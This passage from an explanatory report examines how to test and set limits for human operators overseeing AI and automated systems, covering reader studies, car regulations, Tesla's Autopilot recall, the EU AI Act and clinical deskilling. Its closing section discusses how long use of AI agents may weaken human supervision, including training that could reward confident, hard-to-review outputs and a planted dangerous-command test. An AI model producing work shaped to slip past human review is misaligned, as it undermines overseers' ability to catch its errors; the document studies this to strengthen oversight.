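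### Treating operators as a sample

Radiology researchers have a standard design for this problem, the multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several readers each interpret many cases, often with and without the AI system. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes such studies as a common way to evaluate software that assists clinicians. In the fullest version, every reader interprets every case both with and without the system.

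The analysis treats both the readers and the cases as samples. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, an FDA presentation, explains that it has to account for variation from both if the result is to apply to readers and cases outside the study. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* sets out what each choice allows:

| What the analysis treats as a sample | What the result applies to |
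|---|---|
| Readers and cases | Similar readers reading similar cases |
| Cases only | These particular readers, reading similar cases |
| Readers only | Similar readers, reading these particular cases |

The choice can greatly change the margin of error. In an invented example, five radiologists each read 200 scans with missed bleeds and catch 80% of them on average. An analyst who treats the 1,000 readings as independent will report 80%, give or take 2.5 points. But if the radiologists' own catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, having only five radiologists makes the margin about 12 points either way, and adding scans won't reduce it. The mistake is common. According to *Docs are ROCs* (2020), researchers who average sensitivity and specificity separately almost always calculate the confidence intervals from the number of cases and ignore the number of readers.

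The hospital's trial has a mild form of this problem because each scan appears in two sessions, so two failures might come from one unusually faint bleed.

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* recommends at least four readers, and preferably more, for a claim about readers in general. That can be enough to estimate an average, which these studies usually report. A rated limit depends on operators at the lower end of performance, so the analyst needs to estimate the spread between readers as a separate result.

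A hierarchical model can estimate it. The model gives every operator a separate success rate and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution:

log-odds of catching an error = population average + operator's difference + case's difference

The analyst estimates the operators' average performance and how much they differ together. An operator with few results gets an estimate close to the average, as in the adjustment that Yu and colleagues made for luck. The model can then predict how someone who wasn't in the trial will perform. If the median operator catches 90% of errors and the operators' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 (again invented), one new operator in 20 will catch fewer than 63%.

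Such a prediction needs many more than four or five readers. With five, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even if the analyst knows each reader's rate exactly. The catch rate at the weakest twentieth could then be anywhere from 7% to 77%. With 30 readers, the range narrows to 50% to 71%, which is still wide but could guide a decision.

The model's assumption about how operators differ also has to be roughly right. Most analysts assume that the differences follow a bell curve. In the earlier example, with a strong group and a separate weak one, a single bell curve would describe neither group well. If testers know which group each participant belongs to, they can give each group its own average in the model.

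### Whether any trial can certify the far tail

Even with the best analysis, testing for rarer failures requires more participants. If nobody fails, claiming a 99% success rate requires 299 participants, 99.9% requires 2,995, and 99.99% requires almost 30,000. Weitzel considers large trials unjustifiable in most cases because the manufacturer would have to repeat them for every new specification. The BMW researchers write that studies with more than 100 participants are impossible to conduct, and recommend expert assessments for claims well above 90%.

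"Impossible" is too strong outside simulators and test tracks. Anthropic's planted-command study and the chatbot study by Bean and colleagues each had more than 1,000 participants. If all of Anthropic's testers had refused the command, the result would have supported a claim that at least 99.7% of operators would refuse it. Software makers can therefore test for much rarer failures than carmakers can. But the objection is right that no affordable trial with people will show a failure rate as low as one operator in 100,000.

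Expert assessment doesn't solve this problem. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* compares 15 experts' ratings of seven driving scenarios with the judgements of 49 ordinary participants. This is a sensible way to test whether experts can recognise a difficult situation, but a sample of 49 is too small to show whether they are right about a failure that affects one driver in 1,000. The experts have probably never seen enough such failures to learn from them either. Four other replies to the objection are stronger.

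**Testing the weakest operators.** If the failures come mostly from weak operators, testers can concentrate on them. Suppose testers recruit 59 people from the weakest tenth and all succeed. They can then claim that at least 95% of that tenth would succeed. If they also assume that nobody outside the tenth ever fails, they can claim that at most 0.5% of all operators would fail. With a random sample, they would need 598 participants to claim that. But if they assume only that everyone else is at least as reliable as the weakest tenth, the claim for all operators is still that at least 95% would succeed. That is no stronger than the claim they could make from a random sample of 59, although it also holds for the operators they were most worried about.

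Testers also have to identify the weakest operators. Westerhuis and colleagues expect that a test with only low-skilled drivers could give different results, but they say it is hard to determine who counts as low-skilled. A hospital can rank its radiologists by testing how well they read scans. But if a manufacturer selling to the public selects people who score low on a screening test, many of them may be slow at that test and good at the real task.

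Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* how BMW assessed its first car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They warn of an "approval trap", in which a manufacturer builds a car first and then needs a large fleet and many years of driving to prove it safe. To avoid this, they measure the parts separately and calculate how the whole will behave.

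In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the limited data, their estimated failure rates are about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. The car fails only if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian, and the chance of that is about 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 11 in a million. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, the manufacturer would need about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as much data.

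The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this for a first analysis because the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar, which work in different ways. People reading the same scan are much more alike. If two radiologists each missed 10% of bleeds independently, both would miss the same bleed 1% of the time. But suppose that one bleed in ten is so faint that each radiologist misses it 55% of the time, while each misses only 5% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but even if their misses are independent within each group, both miss 3.3% of bleeds. An analyst who multiplies an AI system's miss rate by the radiologist's will likewise underestimate how often both miss a bleed if both find the same bleeds difficult.

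Modelling can also hide failures that differ in kind from those in the data used to fit the model. One of the 30 drivers in the first Volvo experiment was asleep when the obstacle appeared. If 2% of drivers are asleep, a time budget of a few seconds cannot cover 99% of drivers, but a log-normal curve fitted to the other 98% will still give a reassuring 8.0 seconds.

Werling and colleagues describe a more dependable use of engineering for cars that the driver supervises. Drivers cannot control a lane-keeping system that suddenly turns the wheel hard, even with their hands on the wheel. The manufacturer can limit the steering force so that any remaining error is gentle. This makes the driver's task easier and the safety case less dependent on rare abilities. In their example, they expect the driver to handle the gentle error and suggest class C1, which by Weitzel's calculation would take 299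 successful participants to prove. The last step is therefore still an assumption about the operator, though a much more plausible one than before.

**Adding a margin.** A manufacturer can set a time budget from the trial it is able to run, then add a margin. In the log-normal example, a budget of 5.7 seconds covers 95% of operators, and one 50% longer covers 99.3%. But the benefit depends on the spread, which a small trial measures badly. If the true log standard deviation is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the longer budget covers only 94%. Extra time also doesn't help operators who would never notice the error.

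A manufacturer can release an AI system in stages, starting with a few sites and expanding as evidence accumulates, much as flight testers do. Live use can produce far more data than a trial, but the useful data are the cases the AI system got wrong. If the head-scan software wrongly clears one bleed per 1,000 scans, a hospital that does 100 scans a day would need about 82 years to show that radiologists catch 99.9% of those bleeds. A hundred such hospitals could show it in 300 days.

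Those hospitals would have to find every missed bleed, including unreported ones, and keep the software unchanged for most of a year. The same radiologists would appear many times in the results, so the true number would be higher. The first hospitals to volunteer may also have better staff than the ones that follow. The trial has not ruled out a failure rate of several per cent for patients at those first hospitals, so the early stages need a second reader or some other protection that doesn't depend on the same radiologist.

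## Setting the limit and assigning the duty to keep to it

Suppose the hospital's trial of its head-scan software fails because five of the 40 people on the night rota don't phone about the planted bleed in time. One of the five is among the 24 senior radiologists, and the other four are among the 16 trainees and temporary staff. The hospital can't use the software on the terms it wanted. It has to change the software, the working conditions, the staff or how much the safety case relies on them, and then decide who is responsible for keeping to the new limit.

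### Five responses to a failed test

The right response depends on why people failed. Say that two of the five radiologists found the bleed but phoned too late, two looked at the scan and saw nothing wrong, and one never opened it, not knowing that the software moves scans it marks as clear to the bottom of the list. (These figures are invented, like the hospital.)

| Response | What the hospital could do | Failures it might prevent | Main cost |
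|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign the system | Leave scans marked clear in order of arrival | The late calls and the unopened scan | Suspected bleeds may wait longer, and the hospital needs a new trial |
| Lengthen the time budget | Have the treating team ready in 10 minutes instead of 15 | Calls up to five minutes late | More staff on standby |
| Narrow the conditions or caseload | Allow four scans ahead in the queue instead of six | The late calls | More radiologists at night |
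| Restrict or train the operators | Let only senior radiologists use the software, or teach everyone how it sorts | Four of the five failures, or the unopened scan | A smaller rota, or repeated training |
| Add an automatic fallback | Page a second radiologist if nobody has reported a scan within 25 minutes | The late calls and the unopened scan | A second radiologist on call |

Only the restriction could help with the two radiologists who looked at the bleed and missed it, and only if they were among the four who would lose access. Otherwise the hospital needs software that misses fewer faint bleeds, or a second person to read every scan. If the hospital had recorded only that five people failed, it might have lowered the caseload without fixing this problem.

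The time budget is often hard to extend. The hospital can't move the 60-minute deadline for treatment, so any extra minutes for the radiologist have to come from another step. In a car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour, the sensors have to recognise the problem 36 metres further away for every extra second of warning. A lower caseload is easier to arrange. With four scans ahead instead of six, the radiologist finishes the critical scan after 25 minutes instead of 35, but somebody else has to read the scans that no longer fit in the queue.

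Restricting the software to senior radiologists would leave 24 people to cover the nights that 40 used to share, so each would work two-thirds more of them. The trial measured those 24 on their old rota. They may do worse on the new one, so the results that justified the restriction may not hold once it takes effect.

A fallback requires a safe state, and stopping does not always provide one. A car can stop and a coding agent can leave the files alone, but a pump that stops may deprive a patient of a drug, and a scan that nobody has read is not safe. In *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body with more than 3,000 members, recommends that any AI system that could do harm revert to a safe state when it fails to perform properly. HFES adds that such systems should not require operators to "perform beyond human performance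 limits".

Redesign is usually the first response to consider, because the other four need people to keep following a rule, attending a course or staffing a second post. But it is also the slowest and most expensive response for a buyer, who may have no power to change the product.

### Designing for everyone or choosing the operators

People who favour selection point to pilots. Nobody expects every passenger to be able to fly an airliner, and a type rating works because it tests each pilot on the aircraft they will fly. It may be impossible to make some tasks easy enough for everyone, and a limit that suits the weakest operators can hold back the strongest.

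One reason to design AI systems for everyone is that organisations are poor at identifying who is suited to use them. Yu and colleagues found that years of experience barely predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. Direct tests work better, but they also make mistakes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 drivers are too slow to respond to a car's warning, and that a screening test rejects 80 of them along with 15% of the other 900. Of the 785 drivers who pass, only 20 are too slow, which reduces their share from 10% to about 2.5%. But the test also excludes 135 drivers who could have used the system safely, more than the 80 slow drivers it catches.

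Barring people from operating a tool also harms those who would have benefited from it. The IDx-DR trial showed that briefly trained clinic staff can use the IDx-DR system to screen patients for diabetic eye disease. Suppose 600 people in a district have the disease and will never see an eye specialist. If they all attend a clinic that has the system, it will detect the disease in about 500 of them at the rates found in the trial. If a cautious health authority allows only eye specialists to use the system, it will detect none of these cases, although each examination may be slightly more reliable. Even if less careful staff reduced the detection rate to 70%, the clinics would still find about 400.

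This doesn't justify giving every tool to everyone. A patient whom the system wrongly clears may put off seeing a doctor, which is worse than having no test. The decision should depend on how the weaker operators would do with the tool compared with what would happen without it. In Wiggerich's track study, the drivers without Autopilot did better than those with it, so a driver there would have been safer after losing access, but a patient is not safer after losing access to the only eye test in the district.

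Selection makes most sense where an employer controls who can log in, can test people on the real system and has enough qualified staff to cover the work. Carmakers sell to anyone with a driving licence, and the rules for cars mostly accept any licensed driver. The introduction to the UN's rules on driver assistance raises the possibility of educating and reassessing drivers for these systems, but the rules themselves place no requirements on drivers and require the car to monitor the driver continuously. This is another kind of selection, since it withdraws the system from any driver who isn't paying attention at the time.

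### UN Regulation 157: a car that asks for help and then stops

Many countries approve new types of car under regulations drawn up at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane while the driver does something else. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 kilometres an hour, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130.

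When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the cause is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For something unexpected, such as missing lane markings or a load that has fallen from a truck, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The car then follows a fixed sequence:

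1. The system keeps driving, and the car shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens.
2. Within four seconds, the warning becomes more insistent.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began.
4. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

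A car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at that rate. The system therefore has to issue a demand at least 524 metres, or 19 seconds, before a planned exit, unless it slows down while it waits for the driver. At 60 kilometres an hour, about 200 metres is enough.

A ten-second limit would be doubtful if safety depended on every driver meeting it. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers given a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds on average to take over. Under Regulation 157, a driver who takes that long will probably find the car slowing down or stopped, which is far safer than the car continuing with nobody driving. Because the regulation includes this fallback, the limit can be too short for some drivers without causing a crash.

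The minimum risk manoeuvre used as a fallback still leaves some risk, because a car that can't change lanes by itself stops in its own lane, possibly on a busy motorway. If the car or the system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the system no longer meets its requirements. The fallback also doesn't protect a driver who takes over quickly but badly. During a transition demand, the system may switch off once the driver is holding the wheel and appears attentive, and looking at the road ahead can be enough to count as attentive. Emergency braking stays on, but in the research that Westerhuis and colleagues cite, drivers' control was worst 10 to 20 seconds after they took over, when the lane keeping system would already be off.

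Driver monitoring checks that somebody is available to take over. The system issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver and, within 15 seconds, issues a transition demand. If a driver falls asleep just after giving these signs, the car may drive on for about 55 seconds before it begins to stop. This is tolerable only because the system is responsible for the driving during that time.

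### UN Regulation 171: a driver who must keep watching

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, which the driver has to supervise throughout. It requires the car to check both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. Above 10 kilometres an hour, a driver who looks away from the road must receive a series of warnings:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then |
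|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more intensely, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control without assistance |
| 18 seconds | Started bringing itself to a safe stop |

The rules for hands are more lenient. The car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with hands off, or up to ten if it can confirm that the driver isn't looking away. If the driver's hands stay off, it must add a sound or vibration within another ten seconds.

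These are the latest permitted times, and a manufacturer can warn sooner. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 180 metres before it has to give the first warning and 650 metres before it has to start stopping. In the Volvo experiments, the obstacle came into view about three seconds ahead. A driver could therefore look away for the whole of such an emergency before the car had to give its first warning. The regulation also requires emergency braking, which might help here.

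The regulation's introduction acknowledges that driver monitoring can't directly detect "cognitive disengagement", when drivers have their eyes on the road but their minds elsewhere. Such monitoring would have found little wrong with most of the Volvo drivers who crashed. The introduction also warns that the better the system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it.

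Besides monitoring, the regulation requires that the driver be able to control the system's actions, including its failures, given the driver's likely reaction time. It suggests, for example, limiting how hard the system can turn the wheel, much as Werling and colleagues do. Manufacturers must also guard against foreseeable misuse and may not mislead customers about what the system can do.

The manufacturer must prevent a driver from reactivating the system for the rest of the trip, at least when the driver's prolonged inattention has led the car to begin more than one emergency stop. This lock-out is weak because a driver can ignore every warning until the car starts to stop itself, switch the assistance back on and do the same again before the lock-out applies. Restarting the engine may then be enough to end it.

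The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a March 2026 draft that would revise the rules for detecting driver disengagement, responding when a driver is unavailable, and driving hands-off on roads similar to motorways.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

A US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot shows what can happen when a carmaker gives drivers a limit and does little to enforce it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, the agency examined 956 crashes and set aside about half of them, for example because data were missing or another driver was at fault. The remaining 467 were of three kinds:

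- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

Thirteen of the collisions in the first group were fatal. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the collisions:

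| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 82% of the 135 crashes for which NHTSA had data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's engagement checks, but the checks didn't ensure that they were watching the road. More warning time would have done little without that attention for the 59 whose hazard was in view for at least five seconds.

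The data cover only crashes, so they can't show how many other drivers noticed a similar hazard and braked. They also don't give a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives automatic reports of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. But the comparison with other manufacturers supports the agency's conclusion. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to use in many places. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to steer and switched its steering off when they persisted, while the other systems the agency tested paused and then resumed.

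Tesla had stated that its automatic steering, apart from a separate version for city streets, was intended for controlled-access highways, where traffic doesn't cross. In one of the fatal crashes that the agency reviewed, in July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed on a rural road in Virginia hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The road had cross traffic, so it was outside Tesla's stated limit, but the car did not prevent the driver from using Autopilot there.

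In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, almost every car it had built for the US with automatic steering. It acknowledged that the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update meant to make warnings more effective and show more clearly whether the system was on. According to the news site Teslarati, the update also suspended drivers from using automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

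On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that had received the update. It also cites Tesla's statement that owners have to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers can easily reverse it. The drivers who turn off a check on their attention are probably the ones who need it most. By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure whether their drivers are more attentive. It is unclear whether the agency has reached a conclusion about the remedy.

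NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which still needs a driver to supervise it. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its cameras could not see properly or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. This problem differs from the one with Autopilot because even an attentive driver may not know that the cameras are failing, so stricter monitoring of the driver wouldn't solve it. Tesla would have to make the system detect the failure sooner or stop it from operating in glare.

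In March 2026 the agency upgraded this case to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a possible recall. The case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). A separate investigation, which began in October 2025, covers 2.9 million vehicles and more than 50 reports of traffic-safety violations. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in the agency's records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). According to the records, one of the two systems was engaged, but this doesn't establish that it caused the crash, and redactions limit what anyone outside the agency can check.

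### Who bears the duty under the EU AI Act

Regulation 171 holds the driver responsible for controlling the car, while NHTSA treated drivers' foreseeable misuse as a reason to find a defect in it. The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it at work. The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle approval rules such as the UN regulations. For the other AI systems that it classes as high-risk, four articles deal with the person who oversees the system:

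| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks, considering the knowledge, experience, education and training to be expected of the deployer, and the likely context of use |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the measures for human oversight |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding it and stopping it safely |
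| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

Article 9 also ranks some of the responses to a failed test. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the rest, and supply information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that could easily stop its software from leaving bleeds it misses at the bottom of the list would therefore find it hard to justify relying on a warning in the manual instead.

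These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 law known as the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

None of the four articles explicitly requires a test with representative overseers. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before selling it, against measures and thresholds set in advance, and allows tests in real-world conditions. But a provider could meet the wording by testing the AI system alone. The Act sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't say how many overseers should take part in a test or how able they should be. The best argument that it still requires such tests is that Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a provider can hardly show this without watching some of them try. That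 reading is sensible, but regulators and courts have yet to confirm it. It is also unclear whether the technical standards that European bodies are drafting to support the Act will make the requirement explicit.

Without that requirement, the provider and the hospital can each rely on the other. A provider can design its head-scan software for "a competent radiologist" and say so in the instructions. A hospital can appoint radiologists who are competent by ordinary standards. Both have then gone some way towards meeting their duties, but neither knows how many of the bleeds the software misses will be caught by those radiologists at night with six scans in the queue. The provider is better placed to test this across several hospitals, but only the hospital knows its own rota. A purchase contract could therefore require the provider to supply miss rates for each type of operator and workload,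 and the hospital to confirm that its staff and shifts match the operators and workloads tested.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the human in the loop is or exactly how to comply. The first complaint is only partly fair, since Article 26 requires the deployer to choose someone. But her examples show why appointing a person isn't enough. She writes that some companies dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI, then hired them back as contractors to supervise it. She also cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost that work because they had used AI to do it. Even a qualified reviewer may use AI to do the reviewing if there is too much to review.

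### What HFES and NIST recommend

HFES goes much further than the Act on testing. For safety-critical uses, it wants developers to test AI systems with representative users in realistic conditions. The tests must show that operators can detect the system's failures and take control in time to avoid an accident, even when they are distracted or their vigilance is low. HFES also wants evidence that using the system is at least as safe as doing the task manually, both when the AI works and when it fails. The Volvo experiments could not have provided that evidence because they had no manual group.

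Developers would also have to train operators, show that the training works on people new to the system, and retrain operators after every software update. This would be a heavy burden for a carmaker that sends updates over the internet to two million drivers. The recommendation's supporting text is more practical. Under it, developers should provide follow-on training when an update affects how the AI behaves or how people control it.

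More contentiously, HFES says developers should be liable for how their systems perform, because users often don't understand a system's limits well enough to compensate for them. This fits the Autopilot crashes in which drivers had switched off the steering without realising it. It fits less well if a hospital knows about a tested limit of six scans and lets the queue reach 12. The hospital controls that workload, and holding only the developer liable would give the hospital little reason to hire another radiologist. HFES also has an interest in more testing with users, since many of its members do that for a living, although this doesn't make its argument wrong.

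The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a milder approach in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In the part reproduced in *MAP-3.4* on the website myctrl.tools, NIST asks organisations to define, assess and document how they ensure that operators are proficient. Its suggestions include certifying people to operate an AI system within a defined context and telling them what lies outside its limits. It also suggests involving operators in tests under conditions similar to real use "to help inform operational boundaries", which is close to the idea of a rated operating envelope.

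| | Who must ensure that operators can do the job | Tests with operators | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider through design and instructions, deployer through staffing | Not explicitly required | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| HFES | Developer | Required for safety-critical uses, with proof that operators can take over in time | None |
| NIST | The organisation that develops or uses the system | Suggested | None |

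NIST's certification would let an employer select its operators, while HFES mostly asks developers to build systems that ordinary operators can manage. A hospital could use both approaches by refusing to buy head-scan software without results from representative radiologists, then certifying its own staff on the version it bought. If the six temporary radiologists didn't pass, the hospital would have to block their logins for the software as well as record the result, because the record alone wouldn't stop them from opening the worklist.

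## Checking the limit once the system is in use

A trial measures particular people using one version of an AI system in one kind of workplace. After launch, staff leave, caseloads grow, operators' habits change and the developer updates the system, but the rated limit stays the same until somebody checks it.

### New people and different workplaces

In the invented hospital's trial, one of the 24 senior radiologists and four of the 16 trainees and temporary staff failed. If trainees and temporary staff replace 12 of the senior radiologists over the next two years, and each group performs as it did in the trial, the expected failure rate on the rota rises from 12.5% to about 19%, although nobody has got worse at the job.

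The workplace can also differ from the setting in which developers tested the system. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on observations of and interviews with nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article about the study, the system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes. In the clinics, where nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, it rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade.

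The rejections were a safety feature, since Google had designed the system not to grade poor images. But patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Nobody could have predicted from the laboratory's accuracy figure that patients would need these extra visits, or that slow internet connections would cause further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

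As one remedy, Google considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. The nurses' skill as operators would then matter, and Beede and colleagues found that nurses differed in how well they could assess the photographs. Most felt able to recognise the disease but did not know how to judge its severity. Google would therefore have had to test the nurses before relying on their judgement.

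An AI system may help its operator less later in the working day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analyses 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, about half of them with an AI system that points out possible growths. Adenomas are bowel growths that can turn into cancer. With AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 49.9% of patients who were among their first three of the day, but in 39.9% of later patients. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The study suggests that doctors tire of the alerts, although later patients may also have differed in some way. A trial that gave each doctor three patients a day would have missed the drop.

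### Whether doctors lose skills after using AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to doctors' own detection rates after four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the AI was on some days and off others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months afterwards. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction, to give doctors time to get used to it.

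Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but AI was not the only change. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. He also doubts that doctors with an average of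 more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, a pattern that can occur by chance.

The results from days with AI don't settle the question. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. Doctors searching less carefully on all days could also have lowered both, if the AI made up for only part of the loss. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the extra misses may have been mostly less dangerous growths.

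Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of AI, over 5,013 colonoscopies. The study measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they were using AI. After they stopped, their rate did not differ significantly from their original rate, once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors.

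*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at one Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. The detection rate without AI did not decline. Like the Polish study, this study was observational.

A small loss of skill would be consistent with both the Norwegian and the Polish results, although they appear to conflict. The interval around the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors includes a drop from 28% to 23%, and the Polish interval includes a drop of less than 2 percentage points. The Norwegian study has the better design for this question, because its researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors for longer. Budzyń and colleagues later called their Polish study "hypothesis-generating".

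There is even less evidence about people who learn the job with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials, finds that AI helps these doctors while it is on. The review's priority question for research is how using AI affects their later performance without it. None of these studies reports how often doctors found growths that the AI had missed, the figure that a safety case relying on the doctor would need.

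### Long use of AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. The argument extends Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasions when the machine needs help. It has four steps:

1. An agent does work that its users used to do themselves, so they get less practice at gathering evidence and questioning it.
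2. They lose track of what the agent is doing, which makes its mistakes harder to find and correct.
3. Because the agent seldom needs correcting, they pay less attention and approve more of its work without proper review.
4. If the developer trains the next version on those approvals, the training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which are even harder to review properly.

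The paper reviews existing research and contains no new experiment. It supports the early steps with studies of people who rely too much on AI, interviews with developers, users' own accounts and an essay-writing study that measured brain activity. The last step is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a potential risk. The follow-up colonoscopy studies are also a reason for caution about the first step, because doctors who had used AI for months did not measurably lose skill.

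Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan of many steps as the agent carries it out. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect adapting to be hard, but they don't show that experienced users supervise agents worse than new users do. Experience might also teach users where an agent tends to go wrong.

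Usage records can't settle this either. The Decoder reported that experienced Claude Code users give the agent more freedom than new users do. Some may have stopped checking its work, while others may have stopped approving each step but still watch and interrupt when something looks wrong. More frequent interruptions with experience would favour the second explanation, although experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more interruptions. A better test would be to show new and experienced users the same planted dangerous command. Anthropic's planted-command study compared testers who saw the command at different points in a single session, so it can't show the effect of six months' use.

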